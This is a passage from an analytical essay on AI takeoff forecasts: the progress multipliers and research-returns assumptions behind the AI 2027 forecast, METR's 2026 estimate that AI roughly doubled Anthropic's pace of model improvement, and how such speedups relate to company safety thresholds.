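One endpoint in the published ranges looks like a misprint. For the gap from SAR to SIAR, the 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 human-only years converts to 0.04 to 5.9 calendar years, but the forecast gives 0.04 to 56. An upper bound of 56 years would push the late end of the range for the SIAR's arrival into the 2080s. The forecast's summary puts that end in 2034, which fits a gap of about 6 years. The 56 is probably 5.6 with the decimal point missing.

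For the last gap, the published lower bound is 0.01 years and the formula gives 0.004, a difference of about two days.

Nobody has measured how the multiplier rises between milestones, and the companion forecast shows that a poor assumption about it can distort the results. The AI Futures Project found that its old interpolation had greatly overestimated the speedup from AIs developed before the SC. About half of the difference between the old and new estimates came from a bug, and the rest from an interpolation method that the group now considers too optimistic. Together with a failure to account for diminishing returns, the overestimate had moved the forecast arrival of the SC about two years earlier.

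During takeoff, the same kind of error would matter most between SC and SAR. The formula puts the multiplier at 11 after 2 of the 4 human-only years. But the SC cannot yet choose experiments well, and AI might gain that skill late in the gap. If the multiplier stayed at 5 for three human-only years and then climbed to 25 during the fourth, the gap would take 0.70 calendar years instead of 0.40.

The assumption that the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each equal share of the work makes the two later gaps slightly too long by the forecast's own logic. It implies that every doubling of the multiplier takes the same number of human-only years, but the formula behind the 19 and 95 years assumes diminishing returns, so early doublings take fewer years than late ones. The multiplier should therefore rise faster at the start of a gap than towards the end. Making the rise follow the research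 stock shortens the gap from SAR to SIAR from 0.30 to about 0.25 years, and the last gap from 0.16 to about 0.13.

### How often the company can replace its AI

A smooth rise also implies that every improvement starts speeding up research immediately. Ord argues that models of intelligence explosions leave out the generation time, which is how long an AI's research takes to produce a better AI that does the next round. Growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he expects progress to stop accelerating so sharply once it can shrink no further.

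Under the formula, the multiplier in the last gap doubles from 250 to 500 in 33 days, then to 1,000 in another 17 days and to 2,000 in another 8. Each doubling requires the company to finish a better AI and put it to work, and eight days leaves little time for a long training run or a careful safety test.

If OpenBrain could put a better AI to work only once every three months, starting from each milestone, the three gaps would take a total of 1.3 years instead of 0.85. In the first three months after the SIAR arrives, research would run at 250 times the human-only pace and cover 62.5 of the 95 human-only years. The next AI would raise the pace to about 980 times and finish the remaining 32.5 years in 12 days, so this gap would take 0.28 years instead of 0.16. The gap from SC to SAR would lengthen to 0.54 years and the gap from SAR to SIAR to 0.49.

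Waiting for each milestone before replacing the AI is the slowest case in the table above, at 1.9 years. A slow generation time can therefore roughly double the median forecast, but a takeoff lasting decades would require much longer gaps or much lower multipliers.

### Why the later gaps take less time

Each gap is longer than the last in human-only years but shorter in calendar years, because the average multiplier grows faster than the human-only years do. The human-only years grow about fivefold from each gap to the next, from 4 to 19 to 95. The average multiplier grows sixfold from the gap before the SAR to the gap after it, and then ninefold to the next gap.

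Whether this continues depends on the returns parameter r, the number of times research productivity doubles when the research stock doubles once. Suppose that every jump in capability of a given size multiplies the stock by k. If the stock is S before a jump, the jump takes S × (k − 1) human-only years. The stock is then kS, so the next jump takes kS × (k − 1) human-only years, which is k times as many. Meanwhile, by the definition of r, productivity has grown by a factor of k^r. If AIs do all the research, the multiplier grows by the same factor. From one jump to the next, calendar time therefore changes by a factor of

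k / k^r = k^(1 − r)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each jump takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each jump takes longer, even though the AIs keep getting better.

For illustration, let k be 2.25, as it is between SAR and SIAR with the forecast's median inputs, and let the first of several equal jumps take 100 days:

| r (illustrative) | First jump | Second | Third | Fourth |
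|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 100 days | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 100 days | 85 | 72 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 100 days | 118 | 138 | 163 |

At an r of 2.8, the first jump takes up almost all of the total time. At Tom Davidson's later estimate of 1.2, progress also speeds up, but the four jumps take 318 days instead of 129. Much of the speed in the forecast therefore comes from an r far above 1.

The value of 2.8 follows from Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers for SAR and SIAR, between which the stock grows 2.25-fold and the multiplier tenfold. It is lower than the r of about 4 they calculated because they based the multipliers on a smaller survey answer, which covered only research taste. In the last gap, the stock grows about 3.4-fold and the multiplier eightfold, which implies an r of only 1.7.

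The AI Futures Project describes the acceleration by the ratio of each doubling time of the multiplier to the one before. In the 2025 forecast this ratio was about 0.7, though the same post also gives a figure of 66%. The research stock must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of the multiplier, so the ratio should equal 2^(1/r − 1). With the forecast's median inputs, the stock grows about 7.6-fold and the multiplier 80-fold from SAR to ASI. That makes the average r about 2.2 and the ratio 0.69, close to the forecast's 0.7.

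The group's newer model replaces the assumption that produced this r. On AXRP, Lifland explained it with two parameters, M and β. To make software ten times more efficient, a company must multiply its research stock by 10^β. The more efficient software gives AIs better research taste, which multiplies the company's research effort by 10^M. If M is greater than β, each improvement multiplies research effort by more than the stock had to grow to produce it, so progress accelerates. In the terms used here, r is M/β, so progress again accelerates when r exceeds 1.

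The new parameters improve on the old ones because each refers to something a forecaster can look for in data. Lifland's group infers β from the history of AI software since the 2010s. It estimates M by combining surveys of how much taste varies among a company's researchers with records of how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills.

In the AI Futures Project's median case under these estimates, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple formula, the bottom row of the table. The group attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly AIs acquire taste.

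The new estimate is very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they accelerate at least as strongly as in the 2025 forecast. Among simulations where the SC arrives in 2027, as the takeoff forecast assumes, the acceleration exceeds the old median in 35%. Takeoff continues in the new model even when the ratio is above 1, because the supply of chips keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a one in five chance of more than ten.

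In a stricter kind of acceleration, infinitely many jumps fit into a finite time. With an r of 1.2, the times in the table never add up to more than about 670 days, however many jumps follow. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and treats such a result as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

He also shows that the result depends on assuming that the speed of progress is a power of the level reached, which modellers usually do for convenience. If the speed is instead proportional to the level times its logarithm, each equal jump still takes less time than the last, but the total time grows without limit as jumps are added. For a forecast with only three gaps, how fast the times shrink at the start matters more than whether the total has a limit.

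### How errors in the inputs change the dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation draws the human-only years from wide distributions but always uses the same multipliers, so calendar time within each gap is proportional to human-only time. Each extra human-only year adds 36 days between SC and SAR, 6 days between SAR and SIAR, and 15 hours between SIAR and ASI.

An error in the shortest gap can therefore change the forecast the most. If the true figure for the gap from SC to SAR is 40 years instead of 4, takeoff lasts about 3.6 years longer. If the last gap is 950 years instead of 95, takeoff lasts only 1.4 years longer, although the error is more than 20 times as large in human-only years. Anyone trying to improve the forecast should start with what an SC still lacks as a researcher.

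But an error in one of the three gaps usually comes with errors in the others, because the guess of 5 human-only years from an automated median researcher to an SAR largely overlaps with the first gap and also determines the later ones. The next table varies that guess, keeping the gap from SC to SAR at four fifths of it, as in the medians, and every other input at its median.

| Human-only years from median researcher to SAR | SC to SAR, calendar years | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
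|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 30 | 38 |

Doubling the guess from 5 to 10 years more than triples the length of takeoff, and the gaps no longer shrink. The research stock and the multiplier then both grow eightfold in the last gap, so the implied r is 1. With a guess of 25 years, the upper end of the forecasters' 80% interval, the last gap alone takes three decades. The same model and multipliers can therefore produce forecasts ranging from about a year to several decades, depending only on a guess that most people would find hard to narrow down.

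**Fixed multipliers.** One of the survey-based estimates behind the SAR's multiplier of 25 had a 90% interval of 8 to 139, but the simulation ignores this uncertainty. If the later multipliers stay at 10 and 80 times the SAR's, and the human-only years at 4, 19 and 95, the effect on takeoff is as follows:

| SAR multiplier | Calendar years from SC to ASI |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.85 |
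| 50 | 0.54 |
| 139 | 0.31 |

This range is wide, but much narrower than the range for the human-only years. The published interval for the human-only years between SAR and SIAR has an upper end about 165 times its lower end. If the uncertainty about the multiplier is independent and both quantities are roughly lognormal, including it raises that ratio to about 260 for calendar time. Leaving out the multiplier's uncertainty makes the forecast look too precise, though most of the uncertainty comes from the human-only years.

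Assuming that gaps and multipliers are independent may be too generous, however. Someone who thinks that returns to research fall quickly will expect longer gaps and may also expect lower multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland made modest changes to both in these directions for the last gap. With median inputs, lengthening the gap increases the crossing time from 28 days to 38, and lowering the ASI's multiplier as well increases it to 49.

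A single belief about r can thus change both the number of human-only years and the multiplier they are divided by. A simulation with fixed multipliers cannot include cases where both change together, and one that drew the multipliers independently of the years would include too few of them.

The published medians for the three gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months, while the forecast's median date for ASI is 13 months after the SC. These figures can both be right because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians of its parts.

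Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 30 months, independently of each other. The median of each is 2 months, but the median of their sum is 31 months, because in five of the nine combinations at least one gap takes 30 months. If the two gaps were always equal, the possible sums would be 2, 4 and 60 months, and the median would be 4 months, the sum of the two medians.

The gaps in the forecast are partly correlated. In the simulation, a long first gap tends to go with a long second one, and the median date for the SIAR is eight months after the SC, almost exactly the sum of the two median gaps. The last gap also depends on how many more jumps ASI requires, which has its own very wide distribution. Many simulations that were fast until then become slow, which pushes back the median date for ASI.

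In *AI 2027*, the SAR arrives in August 2027, the SIAR in November and ASI in December, nine months after the SC. Those nine months are close to the sum of the median gaps, so the scenario resembles a world in which every gap is about as long as expected, but the median ASI arrival date over all worlds is later.

Lifland gave AXRP a more recent example of the same effect. His median dates for an automated coder and for an AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Subtracting one median date from another is therefore a poor way to tell how fast a forecaster expects takeoff to be.

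### What the outside forecasters expected

The professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated calendar time as well as human-only years. Four of them gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, with a range of 0 to 2.1. Three of them gave a combined estimate of 1 year from SAR to SIAR, with a range of 0.1 to 2.1.

Their central calendar-time estimates are nearly twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's for the first gap and more than three times as long for the second. Yet they expected the gap from SAR to SIAR to take fewer human-only years, 11.5 instead of 19. At the takeoff forecast's multipliers, 11.5 human-only years would take a little over two calendar months.

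The gap between the two milestones would last a whole year only if AI sped up the research by about 11.5 times on average, compared with 64 times in the takeoff forecast. If the multiplier still rose tenfold over the gap, it would have to start at about 4.5, which is lower than the multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the less advanced superhuman coder.

This comparison is rough, because dividing one combined estimate by another may not give a figure that any of the three believed. They may also have estimated calendar time directly and allowed for delays that the division leaves out, such as training runs or safety tests. But they clearly disagree with the takeoff forecast more about the speedup than about how much research is left.

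## Measuring the speedup inside AI companies

Forecasters have had little besides surveys and coding experiments to check their multipliers against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring a multiplier at a real company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to its internal data. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

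### What METR measured

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It also saw how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become over time, which employees had contributed which advances and how much code some research teams wrote, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free AI usage, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

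The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to about two years of progress at the old pace in a single year.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the chance that METR analysed the data the wrong way. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the gain since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than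 its rivals do, which would cast less doubt on the 1.9 estimate.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased ones rule this out. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the model's technical document. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to trust the scores.

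METR's overall judgement is slightly less precise than the index estimate. Most of the project's staff now think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. That makes the acceleration surprising, because diminishing returns mean doubling the pace takes far more research effort. AI labour is the obvious candidate for the extra effort. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

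The argument relies largely on ruling out other causes, with support from interviews, and it could miss one. AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability. It seems to have started in 2024 with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Some new training method could have had a similar effect at Anthropic in 2025. If human researchers found it without much help from AI, its benefits belong in the no-AI baseline.

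METR lists several other ways it may have overestimated the acceleration. One is that AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own measures, since progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Anthropic's index may concentrate on easily checked tasks even more than Epoch's does. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that it contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which an AI works through many steps on its own.

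Todd considers those skills the most important for a feedback loop in AI research, which is a reason to watch Anthropic's index. But research taste, the main thing a superhuman coder (SC) lacks in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, is much harder to grade than code. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast on the index while their judgement about experiments improved at the old rate.

The baseline may also be too low. METR says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. This would help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4.

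Other considerations suggest a larger speedup. Some growth rates at Anthropic have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice. A full-year average would also be too low for October 2026 if AI's contribution grew during the year, as METR believes it did.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

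Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

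thezvi takes METR to be implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR's own description is more guarded. Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

The redactions make the 80% figure the hardest to check, because readers can see how fast the index grew and how much the answer varies with the method, but little of the evidence about why it grew. The same problem affects METR's forecast. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

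### From twice as fast to a progress multiplier

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically.

There are two ways to get this figure from METR's numbers. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Alternatively, if other causes account for 20% of the extra pace, then without AI Anthropic would be going 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

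The result surprised the AI Futures Project forecasters. Less than three months earlier, a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. They now estimate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and they all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

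But 1.7 is not yet a progress multiplier in the sense of the takeoff forecast. It describes all of Anthropic's progress, including the part that comes from using more computing power, whereas the multiplier covers software alone. Suppose that software and computing power each drove half of past progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, and that computing power still contributes at its old rate. The whole speedup then has to come from the software half:

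1.7 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × m

Solving for the multiplier m gives 2.4. More generally, if a is the overall speedup due to AI and s is the share of past progress that came from software, then

m = 1 + (a − 1)/s

The next table applies this to METR's central judgement, both ends of its range and the figure for all developers. Each case attributes 80% of the acceleration, on a log scale, to AI.

| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Multiplier if software's share is one third | One half | Two thirds |
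|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR, low) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 (METR, central) | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 3 (METR, high) | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The uncertainty about software's share matters less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, but given both, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.2. A multiplier of 1.3 would mean that AI has only a modest effect on research, while 5.2 is the value Kokotajlo and Lifland give a superhuman coder.

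METR's baseline also includes some AI help, because Anthropic's researchers already used AI before October 2025. The AI 2027 team estimated that AI made software progress 1.03 to 1.3 times as fast in early 2025. If the same was true at Anthropic throughout the baseline period, a pace 2.4 times the baseline is 2.5 to 3.1 times the human-only pace.

In other respects, past progress is a reasonable substitute for the imagined no-AI programme, whose staff and chips have grown on trend. That growth sustained the old pace while ideas got harder to find, so it would probably sustain a similar pace today without AI. The substitution fails if Anthropic has recently expanded its research much faster than the trend. METR's confident statement about computing power concerns training, but a company can also speed up research by giving its staff more chips for experiments.

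Using an index also assumes that a point is as hard to gain now as it was in the past. Nobody has observed how long Anthropic's staff would take to make the progress of October 2025 to October 2026 without AI, so METR can only compare it with progress from an earlier period. If points have become harder to gain since then, the true speedup is larger than the index suggests, and if they have become easier, it is smaller.

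If 2.4 is roughly right, AI's effect on research is a little more than halfway, on a log scale, from no speedup to the fivefold speedup of an SC. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. A multiplier of 2.4 could therefore come from AI saving some time on many tasks across the company, without being close to taking over any single job. This means the multiplier isn't evidence that Anthropic's AI has about half of an SC's abilities.

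The estimate also provides little evidence about the multipliers of 25 and above. Those depend on what happens when AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers do, or much better, and McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's study does test the early part of the curve. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's contribution to overall progress was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. With software's share at one half, the multiplier would have risen from 1.4 to 2.4 in those six months, a doubling time of less than eight months.

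### Why labor uplift is a poor substitute

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

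These answers describe labor uplift, or how much more productive AI makes individual workers. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

A labor uplift of 12 and a progress multiplier of 2.4 could nevertheless both be correct. Researchers who work 12 times faster still share the same chips, so much depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. The usual formula for research effort shows how large a labor uplift a company would need to make its software progress 2.4 times as fast without any extra chips:

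| σ | Labor uplift needed, equal weights | Labor uplift needed, computing power two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.89 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2.58 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

The values 0.89 and 2.58 are two of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. In every case the required uplift is much larger than 2.4. Lifland and colleagues similarly warn that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

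The table also shows how METR's study could inform the dispute about computing power. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort when labour and computing power have equal weights, or raise it by half when computing power has a weight of two thirds. If AI has made Anthropic's software progress 2.4 times as fast, then either labour and chips are better substitutes than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI also helps the company get more out of each chip. This evidence is weak because the 2.4 figure rests on METR's guess about causes.

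Several of these values are compatible with the employees' figure of 12, which may be why METR describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. But labor uplifts of 5 or 20 are also consistent with a doubling. Even if employees could judge their own productivity perfectly, the polls would hardly help to distinguish a multiplier of 2 from one of 4.

Employees of AI companies probably can't judge accurately how much AI speeds up their own work. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI actually took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

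If Anthropic's employees overestimate by the same factor, their true uplift is 8. On these numbers, most of the gap between 12 and 2.4 comes from the difference between worker productivity and research progress, and only a small part from overestimation. The bias could be larger for a claim as big as 12, because hardly anyone remembers recent work without AI to compare with.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that newer models materially speed developers up. METR suspects that the developers missing from its second trial included the most active adopters of AI, whose speedup matters most at an AI company.

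Surveys with more careful questions produce smaller estimates of the speedup. In the survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but reported only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on how METR asked. METR had expected speed to increase more than value, possibly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take might need only two of them.

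Asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the time when developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. The people and the work were different, but the contrast is a reason to treat the estimates with caution. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

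Counting output avoids the problem of memory but can exaggerate the speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

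To illustrate such an argument with a simple calculation, suppose that coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and can partly replace the other work, with a σ of 1 between the two. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2. If coding has a weight of one half, the factor is 2.8. If only half of the new code is useful, useful code grows fourfold and the factors fall to 1.6 and 2. An outside estimate from earlier in 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, also put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic fairly low, at 1.4 at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

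Forecasts look much too slow if labor uplift is mistaken for a progress multiplier. A commentator quoted in a LessWrong thread started by wunan discusses an earlier Anthropic system card, in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The commentator suspected that the answers were inflated, but noted that, taken at face value, they would mean even aggressive scenarios such as *AI 2027* had underestimated progress. That follows only if the median of 2 is a speedup in overall progress. If it is a labor uplift, the progress multiplier would be only 1.3 to 1.4, at a σ of 1 and with the weights used above.

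### Safety thresholds in compressed years

AI companies have written speedups of this kind into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company plans to adopt as its models become more dangerous, has included a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The 2025 version defined this as the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year would be roughly 1,000-fold.

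Disagreement about how close Anthropic is to such a speedup began well before METR's study. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

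According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR based its assessment on the published text and on other information Anthropic shared, namely the list of survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The autumn study supports this objection, because METR found a large acceleration at a company where AI still mostly assists human researchers. The objection also applies to any threshold based only on whether AI can replace a researcher.

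Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A fuller, private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate slightly under 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered an overall speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a METR review as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

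The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. Readers could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a speedup of 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went further. She said that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, thezvi reports. McCandlish did not say whether he agreed, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

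Whether Cotra is right depends partly on what has to double. METR estimates that Anthropic's overall pace has roughly doubled, which would be enough if the cause doesn't matter. If only AI's contribution counts, the central estimate is 1.7, which is not enough. If the policy concerned software alone, the corresponding figure would be about 2.4. The 2025 wording refers to the world's most capable model, so under it the whole industry's pace matters as well as Anthropic's, and METR's estimate with all developers included is 1.4.

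METR's baseline period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, while the 2025 wording refers to 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's period, as Epoch AI's finding about reasoning models suggests, then doubling that pace would more than double the older one. But growth in benchmark scores is not the same as growth in effective compute, so METR's figure can't simply replace the one in the policy.

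OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a higher threshold. The April 2025 version rates AI self-improvement as Critical if a model can cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain this for several months. An AI that works as a superhuman research scientist would also qualify. METR studied only Anthropic, so its results cannot show how close OpenAI is to this threshold, but a fivefold speedup is well above the top of METR's range, which is 3.

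This condition is also more demanding than Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold multiplier for an SC. If computing power supplies half of progress and keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 9 times as fast for overall progress to be 5 times as fast. The takeoff forecast would place that software speedup between an SC and an SAR.

The same framework defines its High level, one step below Critical, by labor uplift instead. OpenAI would reach High with a model whose impact equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A company could meet this condition long before its overall progress became five times as fast or, if it were short of chips for experiments, even twice as fast.

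## Other units for the same gaps

Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold uses ordinary years of AI research, in which companies hire people and install new chips, while a human-only year includes no new hires or chips. Other forecasters measure the gaps between milestones in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software). Since December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's own group has used a scale of research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

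| Unit | What it holds fixed | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only years | The staff and its chips | How much progress each year brings, which falls as ideas get harder to find |
| Years at recent rates | The pace of progress | How much extra effort it took to keep up that pace |
| Effective compute | The size of each step, as a multiple of computing power | What an AI can do after each step |
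| Research taste | The distance between a company's median and best researchers | Skills other than choosing and interpreting experiments |

### Years of progress at recent rates

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how many years of ordinary AI progress a software intelligence explosion would compress into one. They put the chance of more than 3 years of progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than 10 years at about 20%. Ordinary progress includes gains from new chips, but the explosion would have to match it through better software alone.

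The unit is easy to picture, because anyone who followed AI for the past three years has seen how much can change in that time. It is also convenient for surveys, because respondents don't have to imagine a research staff without AI. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

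Three years at recent rates is closer to the takeoff forecast's 118 human-only years than it sounds, because the two units diverge quickly. Companies keep adding researchers and chips as ideas get harder to find, so each year at recent rates adds a roughly constant number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. A human-only staff gets no added researchers or chips, so each order of magnitude takes it longer than the last.

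A small forecasting model can be used to calculate one gap in both units. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 each year. At that pace, an order-of-magnitude increase takes about 0.9 years.

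For the human-only staff, computing power stays fixed and only software improves. Let E be software efficiency relative to the start, and β the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. In METR's model, with constant staff and chips, software grows at the rate

R × E^(−β)

where R is the starting rate, about 1.6 for fivefold growth a year. Adding up the time needed for each small improvement gives the human-only years T to reach efficiency E:

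T = (E^β − 1) / (βR)

METR's range for β is 0.3 to 1. The table applies the formula to a gap of three orders of magnitude, with the middle of that range as well as its ends:

| Order of magnitude | Years at recent rates | Human-only years, β = 0.3 | β = 0.65 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Second | 0.9 | 4.1 | 15 | 56 |
| Third | 0.9 | 8.2 | 66 | 560 |
| Whole gap | 2.7 | 14 | 84 | 620 |

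The same gap is less than three years in one unit and anywhere from 14 to 620 in the other. (The starting pace already includes some help from AI. Removing it would lengthen the human-only years by at most 27% on METR's assumptions.)

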